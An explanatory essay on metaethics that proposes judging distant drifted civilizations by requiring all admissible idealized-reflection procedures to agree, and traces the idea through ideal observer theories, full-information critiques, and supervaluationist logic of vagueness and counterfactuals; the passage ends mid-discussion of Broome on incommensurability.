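# Supervaluation over reflection procedures as a way to judge far futures

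## The question and the proposed rule

Supervaluation over reflection procedures is a proposed way to judge distant futures whose inhabitants care about very different things from us. A reflection procedure is a specified way of getting from a person's current values to the values they would reach by thinking under ideal conditions. The proposal applies supervaluation, a method of reasoning with vague words, to these procedures. A future is definitely good only if every legitimate procedure would lead to the verdict "good", and definitely bad only if every one would lead to "bad". If legitimate procedures would lead to different verdicts, the future's value is indeterminate, meaning that nothing settles it.

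### Whose values should do the judging

Value drift is change over many generations in what a population cares about. It can come from selection, when people with certain values leave more descendants or gain more power than others, from culture, or from people deliberately altering their own minds. A drifted civilization is a population of our descendants whose values have drifted far from ours.

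The economist Robin Hanson sketches one in *On Evolved Values*. Evolution favoured whatever made our ancestors leave descendants, yet humans ended up with a jumble of habits and desires that they understand poorly, and few of them aim to have as many descendants as possible. Inherited habits may fail in a strange environment, but a creature that knows it wants more descendants can still work out which actions will produce them. Hanson therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply value having more descendants and will know that they do. He counts this among the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

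Nobody can test the prediction now, and it assumes that selection will continue for a very long time. In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry that values such as consciousness and beauty may lose out to the "locust-like" pursuit of growth and power for their own sake. He thinks this could happen even after people have learned to build AI systems that share their goals.

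Suppose the descendants Hanson describes fill a galaxy, and friendship and music survive among them only where these raise the birth rate. Is that a good future?

Someone alive today will probably say no, judging by her own values. The ancient Greeks could have judged us by theirs in the same way. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that if the Greeks had used a powerful AI to fix the future according to their own values, it is hard to see how they could have avoided dooming later generations. Anyone who wrote down a definition of "liberal democratic values" today and locked it in for a million years would be taking the same risk.

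Judging the future by today's values also raises the question of where to stop. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explores the idea that value is fragile, so that even slightly different values, pursued with enough power, lead to a worthless universe. If so, other living humans are a threat as well as distant descendants, and so is one's own later self, whose values may have changed after reading a book or falling in love. A person could then trust only her present self with the future. Carlsmith does not hold this view; he thinks that a great many humans would create a decent future. The argument also depends on value being fragile, and someone who rejects that premise can judge by present values and still welcome a good deal of change. The charge of parochialism therefore does not refute judging by today's values, though it does make them seem a poor final standard.

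Letting the drifted civilization judge itself goes wrong in the opposite way. Hanson's descendants want descendants and have them in enormous numbers, so they approve. But nearly any civilization would approve of itself, because it would judge by its own values. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* makes the same point about a single person. Someone who can brainwash you into wanting only paperclips can probably also make you look back on the brainwashing as the moment you understood what matters. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is too easy to get, and the argument seems to apply to whole civilizations nearly as well. Disapproval would be more informative, for example from a population trapped in a rivalry that all its members hated.

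### Idealized values

A third standard lies between the two. Suppose someone wants to drink what is in her glass because she believes it is gin, when it is actually petrol. It seems natural to go by what she would want if she knew, and to call her present preference a mistake. Her idealized values are, roughly, what she would care about after every correction of this kind.

Most people who appeal to idealized values want more from them than this. In the same Arbital article, a man believes that he campaigns against green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would drop the campaign. He would lose an aim, whereas the petrol drinker keeps hers, a pleasant drink, and learns how to achieve it. Carlsmith suspects that ideal reflection appeals to people partly because they are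 thinking of cases like the petrol drinker's, when it is mostly needed for cases like the campaigner's.

Idealizing subjectivism is the theory that gives idealized values their full authority. In Carlsmith's definition, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes towards it (wanting it, endorsing it, caring about it) after some idealization procedure. The words "and because" rule out the view that value exists independently of us and that perfectly informed people would always detect it. Someone with that view would accept the "if and only if", but would say that the informed people approve of a thing because it is good, whereas an idealizing subjectivist says it is good, relative to them, because they would approve. Much of the theory's attraction is that it allows people to be wrong about their own values.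 Carlsmith grants the awkward consequence that a perfectly coherent being could want as much suffering as possible without making any mistake relative to itself.

### Reflection procedures, starting points and admissibility

The phrase "what she would value after ideal reflection" is incomplete until someone says what the reflection consists of. Lukas Gloor's *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in his series on moral anti-realism, divides a reflection procedure into an environment (the resources and options available) and a strategy (how the person uses them).

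Gloor's favourite environment for reflection is a comfortable house by a lake with a superintelligent adviser that knows every school of philosophy and tries not to push any of them. The person can run experiments on simulated copies of herself, for example to learn what she would have come to value if she had started reading the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before it. She can also question historical figures, or hand the final decision to a copy whose judgement she trusts. At the end, she or that copy gives the adviser a precise specification of values, and those are her idealized values. Strategies range from conservative, where the person guards convictions she already has, to open-minded, where she learns as much as she can before forming any. Gloor thinks that neither extreme suits most people and that no single strategy is best for everyone.

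A reflection procedure also needs a starting point, the person or population whose present values it takes as input. This choice matters a great deal when judging a civilization whose values have drifted. If Hanson's descendants reflected carefully for centuries, they may still want more descendants, only with better arguments, and their self-approval would again be empty. It is more interesting to start from present-day people and ask what they would think of the descendants after reflecting.

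A procedure is admissible if it counts as a legitimate way to idealize the values a person starts with. Learning that the glass holds petrol is clearly admissible. Carlsmith lists blows to the head, brainwashing and neural rewiring as changes that don't count as reflection, since any of them could make a person want to eat as many bricks as possible. There is serious dispute about where to draw the line between admissible and inadmissible procedures.

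### The agreement rule

Fix a starting point *s*, and let A(*s*) be the set of procedures that are admissible for it. Each procedure in A(*s*) yields a set of idealized values, and each set of idealized values yields a verdict on a given future F. The agreement rule is then:

- F is determinately good if and only if every procedure in A(*s*) leads to the verdict that F is good.
- F is determinately bad if and only if every procedure in A(*s*) leads to the verdict that F is bad.
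- If the procedures lead to different verdicts, the value of F is indeterminate.

A few consequences follow from the word "every". A single dissenting procedure is enough to block a verdict, however many agree. Admitting a further procedure can therefore remove determinate verdicts but never add any, so people who are generous about what counts as legitimate reflection will find fewer futures determinately good or bad. There must also be at least one admissible procedure, since with none at all every future would trivially come out both good and bad. Mixed cases can still be informative. If some procedures lead to "good" and the rest to "neutral", it is indeterminate whether F is good, but F is determinately not bad. (A future that every procedure rates neutral is determinately neutral, and raises no difficulty.)

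Two reflection procedures might lead the same person to opposite conclusions. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce bliss. People who use them regularly come to see their time inside as the highest good because the reward is so strong, though the pleasure does not differ in kind from that of travel or good food. A woman who now cares more about other things, such as knowledge and friendship, could reflect on the machines in two ways. In one procedure, she tries everything, including the machines. In the other, she learns every fact about the machines and spends years talking with their users, but never gets in. The first procedure might leave her thinking machine life is the best there is, while the second might leave her thinking it is a waste, worse than no life at all.

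If the members of a drifted civilization all live in such machines, she would call it good after the machine visits and bad after the conversations. If both procedures are admissible, its value relative to her is indeterminate. Someone may object that the machine visits amount to getting her addicted. If that procedure is excluded and the remaining ones all lead to the same verdict as the conversations, the same civilization is determinately bad. The verdict can therefore depend entirely on which procedures are admissible. By contrast, if the civilization consists of people in pointless agony, both procedures presumably lead to "bad", and it is hard to think of a respectable third that would not.

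Reflection procedures could lead to different conclusions even without exotic technology. Carlsmith and Gloor both expect that the order in which someone meets arguments and experiences could change the views she ends up with, even if she eventually meets them all. Neither has evidence from anything like ideal reflection, since nobody has ever carried it out. How often admissible procedures would disagree is an open empirical question.

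### Indeterminate is not the same as unknown

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, separates the two with a pair of stories about a promise. In the first, which he takes from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, you may have promised to vote for Mary in a party election, but it was a long night and you cannot remember. There is a fact about whether you promised, but you don't know it. In the second, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous, and you were drunk enough that it is unclear whether you could bind yourself to anything. You know all the relevant facts, and they do not settle whether you made a promise.

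A future's value can be unknown or indeterminate. If every admissible procedure would lead to the verdict "good" but nobody has run them, the future is determinately good and we do not know it, so more thinking would help. If the procedures would disagree, the future's value is indeterminate, and even knowing all their results would not settle it. Gloor describes a similar condition when he calls a person's values under-defined, meaning that there is no uniquely correct way to identify what she values, even given everything there is to know about her. He adds that this comes in degrees. The two conditions can also occur together, because today we mostly do not know whether a given future's value is indeterminate.

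Williams leaves open whether the doubt in borderline cases is ordinary ignorance. Epistemicists think it is. They hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which we cannot locate. An epistemicist could still sort futures by whether the procedures agree, but would take disagreement as a sign that there is an answer we cannot know.

### What the rule assumes about value

The agreement rule requires a set of procedures and their verdicts, and an idealizing subjectivist can supply both. It does not require moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, or would think, about them.

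A realist can use the rule too, provided she thinks the word "good" is vague, as moral words seem to be. One example Williams collects is taking blood from a person: taking a drop is fine, taking all of it is not, and no particular drop seems to make the difference. Such a realist could treat each admissible procedure as arriving at one permitted way of drawing the line around "good". Agreement among the procedures would then pick out the futures that fall on the same side of every permitted line. She has to assume that the procedures together reach all the permitted lines, because otherwise they could agree about a future that a missed line would classify differently. A realist who thinks "good" is perfectly precise should instead conclude from a disagreement that at least one procedure has gone wrong and that the value of the future is merely unknown.

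The label "anti-realist" matters less here than one might expect. In *I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined*, Gloor grants that there are some moral facts in a weak sense, but he holds that beyond a core of self-evident principles, expert opinion would not converge even if the experts could consult a superintelligent oracle. One reply was that anybody who grants such facts might more accurately call himself a realist.

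No earlier text that states the agreement rule in full has turned up. The rule combines two literatures that developed largely separately. The procedures come from theories of ideal reflection. The requirement that they all agree comes from the logic of vagueness, where supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every permitted way of making its vague words exact. The nearest thing to a precedent is a passage late in *On the limits of idealized values*. After conceding that his possible idealized selves may never converge, Carlsmith suggests that it would still be a mistake for him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves favours it. He also uses the usual example of vagueness, that some people really are bald although nobody can say exactly who qualifies.

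That is very close to the "determinately bad" half of the rule. But Carlsmith offers it tentatively and about his own choices, and he is also willing to give some weight to what most of his idealized selves favor. The agreement rule gives no weight to a majority, and it extends the test from one person's projects to whole civilizations.

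## 1952 to 1995: Ideal observers, and the discovery that ideal reflection may end in different places

The idea that a better-informed version of ourselves should judge our values is much older than the worry about civilizations whose values have drifted. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered whether a man's future good is whatever he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Between 1952 and 1989 four philosophers made the idea more precise. They differed over who should judge and what to improve in the judge, and critics did not show how serious a problem it is if improved judges disagree until the mid-1990s.

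### Four idealized judges

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952 is about what moral words mean. On his account, to call an act wrong is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning able to vividly imagine everything that everyone goes through. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth restricts the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was wrong.

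This definition does not refer to the speaker or the speaker's community, so Firth's theory is absolutist. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory by arguing that it can explain genuine disagreement between communities. Under Firth's theory, two communities that disagree about an act make opposite claims about the same observers, so at most one of them is right.

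But "any" here means "every". Suppose one ideal observer would approve of a future and another, equally qualified, would be appalled by it. Then it is false that every ideal observer would approve, and also false that every one would be appalled. A definition like Firth's makes that future neither good nor bad, whereas the agreement rule makes its value indeterminate. Such a split is a real possibility, since normal people differ in temperament and nobody has shown that impartiality would remove every difference.

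Richard Brandt at first worked with an ideal observer, though he wanted a standard for checking moral judgements more than a definition. In 1979 he proposed something nearer to a reflection procedure, which starts from an actual person. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The person brings the relevant information to mind, vividly and repeatedly, and sees which desires are left. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives everyday examples of why this seems like progress. A philosopher who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. His wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard fades when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

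Brandt could allow two people to end up with different desires, but he needed each person to end up with a definite set. His definition doesn't specify the order in which a person learns the facts, so it gives each person a single answer only if the order makes no difference.

Brandt's person and Firth's observer both judge from the improved position, which causes a problem. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no wish to look it up because she already knows. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by turning the informed self into an adviser. He imagines an actual individual, A, and a counterpart, A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about herself and her circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, knowing that A will have to live A's life with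 A's limitations.

Railton's account allows what is good to differ from person to person. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, stresses that the account is relational and does not apply to all rational subjects, though Railton does not think this makes it unreal. My good depends on my adviser and yours on yours, so our advisers can disagree without either of us being mistaken. However, Railton writes as though each person had only one A+ to ask, an assumption that critics later attacked.

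In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted as Lewis 1999), David Lewis proposed that, roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He does not require calm or impartiality. To find out whether life in a drifted civilization is a value, a person would imagine living it as thoroughly as she could and then notice whether she wanted to want it.

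Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises, and what follows from a split depends on the answer. If "we" means all of humanity, then anything over which fully acquainted people would still divide is not a value, and there may be few values left. If "we" means the speaker and people like her, each group has its own values, and two groups can both be right. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, "but it comes too close for comfort." Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories of this kind. The problem is acute for drifted descendants. If they belong to "we", then a galaxy of people who care only about having descendants could stop friendship from being a value. If they don't, we are judging them by dispositions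 they do not share. The agreement rule avoids the question by making the starting point explicit, but somebody still has to choose that starting point.

### Can anyone compare the lives?

All four accounts require a judge who takes in a great deal. In the mid-1990s three papers examined whether a single person could do this. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. He argued that some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias (a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 sets out both claims). A judge who lives through the candidate lives one after another therefore comes to each new life already shaped by the last.

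Amnesia could let the judge experience each life fresh. The judge would forget each life before living the next, then recover all the memories together at the end. Sobel has two objections. First, suddenly remembering a life, from an outlook formed by dozens of others, may be very unlike having lived it, so the judge might still misjudge each life. Second, the judge might go mad. One could stipulate a judge who stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go mad, and then no suitable judge would exist.

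These objections are tentative, and they rest on guesses about minds under conditions that no mind has met. If they worked, they would show that there is no idealized verdict at all. The premise that some lives have to be lived before they can be judged is also open to doubt. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by gwern, collects the replies in the literature. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 doctoral thesis that a judge could assess a life without taking up its point of view, because he found it hard to see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, the judge needs neither serial lives nor amnesia. In a master's thesis of the same year, Stephen Campbell kept the requirement that the judge experience the lives but asked for less precision. His judge compares lives in pairs, breaks ties with points, and ranks them accurately though not with perfect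 precision, as we do with flavours of ice cream.

Gwern's own reply is that Sobel assumes the judge must never err. Any moral theory can lead to mistakes in sufficiently strange cases, so rejecting a theory for this would mean rejecting all of them. The reply works well if the idealized judge is a guide to a value that exists independently, because a guide can be useful without being perfect. It works less well for an idealizing subjectivist. If the judge's verdict is what makes something good, it is hard to explain what the judge's errors would be errors about. Crazy88 and co-author make nearly the same distinction when they say that a definition of value needs a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a technique for finding out what someone values does not.

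Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a deeper problem, starting from choices between a secular and a religious life, or a life in the arts and one in business, where each option would turn us into a different person with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which does not change your tastes. Someone choosing whether to live in close sympathy with other people or stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to keep, and she must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no personality remained to prefer one to the other.

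If this is right, then for some pairs of lives no idealized verdict exists. Norlin thinks Rosati has not proved it. He writes that she can ultimately only insist that trying to imagine such a judge leads to vexing problems. He adds that her arguments count only against theories on which the judge knows everything about the options, and that she might accept a theory on which the judge knows all that she is capable of knowing. Still, drifted civilizations are close to the worst case for the full-information version. Appreciating a life in which nothing matters except leaving descendants may require dulling the same sensibilities that let a present-day person appreciate friendship. A future of pointless agony is much less of a problem, since nobody needs a special personality to see what is wrong with it.

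Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but worries more about practicalities. Learning enough could take many lifetimes, and a person's judgements may keep changing as she learns more. Limiting her to the science of her own day would make her good depend, implausibly, on when she was born. Gwern answers that a sufficiently powerful mind would find none of this hard, and dismisses the "laws of psychology" as one of many possibilities that physics allows. But the more powerful the mind, the less clear it is that its verdict belongs to the original person. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

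So the critics have not shown that idealized verdicts never exist, but they make it credible that some procedures end without one. Read strictly, the agreement rule calls a future determinately bad only if every procedure leads to "bad", so a single procedure that ends without a verdict is enough to block that conclusion. It would be odd if a future of agony stopped being determinately bad because one imagined judge went mad while reflecting. It seems more sensible to treat a breakdown as a sign that the procedure was inadmissible, but if every procedure broke down, there would be none left to apply the rule to.

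### Why should the verdict matter?

Some objections grant that the idealized judge would reach a verdict but question its authority. Sobel's last objection is that this judge, used to a far richer existence, might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might think the same of ourselves if we suffered severe brain damage. The judge would be reacting to the contrast between the two lives rather than to how the ordinary life goes. The same distortion could lead a very well informed judge to feel contempt for any future inhabited by people of ordinary abilities.

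Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. If someone freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser must be able to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, but if she has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Norlin compares her to a chocolate-hater told that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order black bottom pie. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to a related charge, that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so cannot handle questions about what kind of person to be. He counts her ideals among her motives, which helps only if she already wishes she were kinder.

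David Enoch asked a more basic question in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* If our responses make things good, as idealizing subjectivists hold, why improve the responses first? We want a watch to have charged batteries because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch with flat batteries may get it wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and nobody would have a reason to charge it. A realist can easily explain why we should improve our responses, since she thinks they track something independent of them, but the subjectivist seems unable to give that explanation.

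A reply starts from a case in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unsatisfying. Her mistake is about the marriage, not about value. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. If she were informed, her desire would respond to the real option, and this gives a subjectivist a reason to inform her.

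The reply seems good, but it justifies only correcting her beliefs about what the options are like. It does not obviously justify making her impartial, more empathetic, or calmer. Someone who accepts only this reply should be strict about which procedures to admit, and will probably end up with fewer procedures and fewer disagreements among them.

### Several verdicts

The remaining arguments assume that idealized verdicts exist but claim that there are too many of them, and only these arguments lead towards the agreement rule. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so her fully informed outlook will change as well, and her idealized self today may give advice that conflicts with her idealized self's advice tomorrow. Crazy88 and co-author consider three ways out and find a problem with each. Picking one moment, say the 387th, is arbitrary. Combining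 the views requires some way of weighing one self's preferences against another's. Claiming that the selves all agree requires an argument that nobody has supplied.

Part of this variety comes from different starting points, since the woman's values next year will differ from her values today. The agreement rule holds the starting point fixed, but procedures that begin from the same values can still diverge for at least three reasons.

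One is the order of information and experience. Let *a* and *b* be two experiences, each of which takes a person's values *v* and returns changed values. The order is harmless only if *a*(*b*(*v*)) = *b*(*a*(*v*)), and nothing guarantees that. Sobel's claim that one life can bias a person against another amounts to saying that sometimes the two sides differ. A woman who spends ten years in a convent and then ten in business may see the second decade as a distraction from God, while the same woman in the opposite order may see the convent as an escape from responsibility. Both have had all the same experiences. Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders, though many of these might well end in the same place. Amnesia would remove the problem if it worked, so Sobel's doubts about amnesia, which he aims at the existence of any verdict, may do more to show that there are several. (Carlsmith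 later made the order argument about arguments as well as lives.)

Another is the weight a person gives to principles against intuitions. Suppose a woman accepts the principle that a civilization is good if its members get what they want, yet is horrified when she pictures the galaxy that Hanson's descendants have filled. She can give up the principle or learn to distrust her horror, and more facts may not help her choose. Firth asks for consistency, which she can achieve either way. Railton rules out cognitive error and failures of instrumental rationality, but neither choice need involve them. Gloor's conservative and open-minded strategies are in part policies for making this choice.

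Ideal reflection may also end in different places because theorists idealize different traits. Firth makes the judge dispassionate and disinterested. Railton's A+ gains information and brainpower but keeps her loyalties, and Lewis improves only the judge's imaginative acquaintance with the thing being judged. In 1982, John Harsanyi added the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. A dispassionate judge could welcome a drifted civilization that had lost music, while a more partial judge would be heartbroken by the loss. Neither seems to be making a mistake, and each list of traits looks reasonable on its own. Unlike with order, more experience cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what counts as improvement.

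In a comment on gwern's post, a reader called torekp argued that this sort of multiplicity need not be a problem, and that Sobel was asking for too much determinacy. A good definition of "bald" should not call one head bald and the next not bald when they have almost the same amount of hair, and an account of well-being can likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. If some of his well-informed selves would recommend one life and others another, he would conclude that the lives are incomparable. This differs slightly from the agreement rule. If two lives are incomparable, it is settled that neither is better, whereas under the agreement rule it is unsettled which is better. His comparison with baldness fits the agreement rule better. He also put the point in terms of the closest possible worlds in which he is well informed, and logicians had already worked out what to say when several such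 worlds are equally close and differ.

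## 1966 to 1997: Supervaluation is built for logic and vagueness, then applied to value

Supervaluation began as a way to handle names that refer to nothing. The sentence "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is easy to understand, but Pegasus does not exist. Van Fraassen (1966) remarks in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* that one can invent ways to give the sentence a truth value, but it is hard to find a plausible reason to call it true or false. Some logicians built unusual logics with more than two truth values for such sentences. Others assigned the sentences an arbitrary truth value because the choice mattered little. Van Fraassen took the second approach but used all the arbitrary assignments at once.

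Suppose a language has one predicate, "is fast", and two names, "Bucephalus", which refers to Alexander the Great's horse, and "Pegasus", which refers to nothing. Suppose also that Bucephalus was fast. A classical valuation gives every sentence the value true or false. Simple sentences about things that exist get the value that matches the facts, simple sentences about Pegasus can get either value, and the values of longer sentences are worked out from those of shorter ones in the ordinary way. There are therefore two classical valuations here, one on which Pegasus is fast and one on which he is not. On the supervaluation, a sentence is true if it is true on every classical valuation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise has no truth value.

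So "Pegasus is fast" has no truth value, and neither does "Pegasus is not fast". But "Pegasus is fast or Pegasus is not fast" is true, because each valuation makes one half of it true, though which half varies. Van Fraassen proved that every theorem of the standard logic he started from stays true in this way, even when it contains empty names. He did have to give up the familiar inference from "everything is fast" to "Pegasus is fast". What holds of everything that exists need not hold of Pegasus, so in a world where everything is fast, "If everything is fast, then Pegasus is fast" has no truth value.

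### Borderline cases

Philosophers widely agree that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. Henryk Mehlberg had already sketched a supervaluational treatment of vague words in 1958, and Kit Fine developed a full theory in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). A precisification is an admissible way of making a vague word exact. Piggins and Salles give the example of "old" in *Instances of Indeterminacy* (2007). One precisification draws the line at 60 years and another at 65, but nobody who understands the word would draw it at 10. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words completely precise, and Fine identifies truth with supertruth.

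Any assignment of truth values would do for sentences about Pegasus, but precisifications have to respect what the words mean. Fine shows why with a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" should also be indefinite, since it amounts to "The blob is pink", but "The blob is pink and the blob is red" should be false, since nothing is both. Both sentences join two indefinite halves. No truth table for "and" can give them different values, even with "indefinite" as a third value, because a truth table uses only the values of the halves.

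Every admissible precisification of "pink" and "red" puts the blob under one word or the other and never both, so "pink and red" is false on all of them. Fine calls such links between borderline cases penumbral connections. Some concern a single word. For example, if one shade counts as red, any redder shade must count as red too. Others connect several words, and Fine suggests that if sociology is a science then so is psychology. He also holds that the ways a word could be made more precise are already part of its meaning, so anyone who understands "red" has some grasp of how to sharpen it. On this view, it would be pedantic not to call a sentence true if it is true whichever precise meaning one chooses.

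### Truth at every point

The formal core fits in a few lines. Let P be a set of points, at least one, where each point stands for a complete and admissible precisification. Then:

- Every simple sentence is either true or false at each point.
- "Not X" is true at a point if and only if X is false there, and "X or Y" is true at a point if and only if at least one of X and Y is true there. "Something is G" is true at a point if and only if at least one thing is G there.
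- X is supertrue if it is true at every point in P, and superfalse if it is false at every point in P.
- "Determinately X" is true at a point if and only if X is true at every point in P.

The last clause is the simplest version. In more elaborate versions, evaluation at each point depends on only some of the others, which matters if "admissible" is itself vague.

Suppose a hundred men stand in a line, ordered from the thickest hair to none at all, and "bald" has only three admissible precisifications, which make the first bald man number 60, 61 and 62 respectively. "Man 61 is bald" is true on the first two precisifications and false on the third, so it is neither supertrue nor superfalse. "Man 61 is bald or man 61 is not bald" is true on all three, so it is supertrue. "Someone is the first bald man in the line" is also supertrue, because there is a first bald man on every precisification.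 But no man is the first on more than one of them, so there is nobody of whom it is supertrue that he is the first bald man.

This is how supervaluationists answer the ancient paradox in which one hair never makes a difference and therefore everybody is bald. On every admissible way of making "bald" precise, one hair does make a difference somewhere, so the paradox's main premise is superfalse, but the theory does not single out any hair as the decisive one. Value drift could follow a similar pattern. Suppose our descendants' values drift a little further from ours each century, and every admissible reflection procedure counts the early centuries as good and the late ones as not good. Then it is determinately true that some century is the first that is not good, even if each procedure picks a different one.

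### What someone would value if she reflected

For Fine, making a word more precise settles open cases without reversing settled ones, but reflection can reverse settled ones too. The man who campaigns against green shoes has no doubts about his cause today, yet he would drop it after seeing the printout of his emotions. Fine's best argument for supertruth is that only it meets four conditions at once, one of which is that definite truths stay true as the language becomes more precise. Idealized values can violate that condition, so anyone who requires all reflection procedures to agree needs a different justification.

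Counterfactuals, sentences about what would have happened, are a closer model. In the late 1960s, Robert Stalnaker proposed that "If X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the possible world most like ours among those where X happens. David Lewis, whose dispositional theory of value came later, objected that several worlds may tie. In a standard example, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, could have been compatriots if Bizet had been Italian or if Verdi had been French, and neither world seems closer to ours. For Lewis, roughly, a counterfactual is true only if Y happens in all the closest worlds, so "If they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is false, and so is "If they had been compatriots, Bizet would not have been Italian."

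Stalnaker replied in *A Defense of Conditional Excluded Middle* (1981) by supervaluating. Each point is now a way of breaking the ties, which picks out one closest world for each supposition. "Bizet would have been Italian" is true at some points and false at others, so it is indeterminate, but "Either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not have been" is true at all of them. Part of Stalnaker's evidence is that people talk as though "would" picks out a single outcome, even when nothing determines which. If someone says that President Carter has to appoint a woman to the Supreme Court and you ask which woman, they can answer that it needn't be any particular one. But if they say that Carter *would have* appointed a woman if there had been a vacancy, it is very odd for them to add that he wouldn't have appointed any particular woman, just some woman or other.

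"What she would value if she reflected ideally" is such a counterfactual. The if-clause does not say which books she reads first, or whether she guards her convictions or holds them loosely, so there may be several equally good ways to fill it in. The woman thinking about a civilization that lives in bliss machines would approve after trying the machines and disapprove after only studying them. On Stalnaker's treatment, it is indeterminate whether she would approve. On Lewis's, it is false that she would approve and also false that she would disapprove, so an idealizing subjectivist who follows Lewis should conclude that the civilization is neither good nor bad. Firth's definition had the same result when his ideal observers disagreed. An idealizing subjectivist who instead combines her definition of value with Stalnaker's logic of "would" can arrive at the agreement rule, though Stalnaker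 was not writing about value.

The fit is not perfect, because being similar to the actual world is not the same as being a legitimate way to reflect. The most similar world in which a busy person spends ten years rethinking her values may well be one in which she joins a cult, whereas Gloor's lake house with a superintelligent adviser is very far from anything that would actually happen. The agreement rule keeps Stalnaker's structure but replaces similarity with admissibility.

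### Rankings that only partly agree

Economists arrived at a similar structure while studying welfare and inequality. In 1970 Amartya Sen considered a planner comparing two states of a two-person society, each better for a different person. If the first state is much better for one person and only slightly worse for the other, the planner can reasonably prefer it without an exact method for weighing one person's gains against the other's losses. If the gains and losses are similar, she may be unable to rank the states. Sen generalized the idea in his 1973 work on economic inequality. He thought the concept of inequality was too imprecise to single out one of its many measures, so he recommended the intersection of their rankings, in which one distribution counts as more unequal than another only if it is more unequal on every relevant measure.

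His later work on well-being uses a range of weights in much the same way. Suppose someone's health and literacy are both at level 5, and she could move to health 8 and literacy 3. If health has weight *w* and literacy has weight 1 − *w*, the move changes her well-being by 3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2, which is positive when *w* is above 0.4. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, the move raises her well-being on some reasonable weights and lowers it on others, so it is neither an improvement nor the reverse. Moving to health 8 and literacy 4 is better on all of them, since the change is 4*w* − 1, which is positive throughout the range. Narrowing the range to between 0.5 and 0.7 would make the first move an improvement too, so the conclusion depends on which weights count as reasonable.

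Piggins and Salles think Sen came remarkably close to supervaluation and needed only one small change. When measures of inequality disagree about whether one distribution is more unequal than another, Sen's method treats the claim that it is more unequal as false. A supervaluationist would call that claim neither true nor false, and would call it false only if it were false on every measure.

John Broome argued for something like this change in his 1997 essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?*, which Piggins and Salles set out in detail. Broome imagines a continuous series of churches, from a gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey, which is much less impressive than Stonehenge, to St Peter's in Rome, which he finds more impressive. He thinks there is no determinate answer to whether some churches in the middle, such as Salisbury Cathedral, are more impressive than Stonehenge. This does not mean that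 they equal Stonehenge in impressiveness. If Salisbury did, a very slightly grander church would be more impressive than Stonehenge and a very slightly plainer one would be less impressive, so the middle zone would contain only one church.

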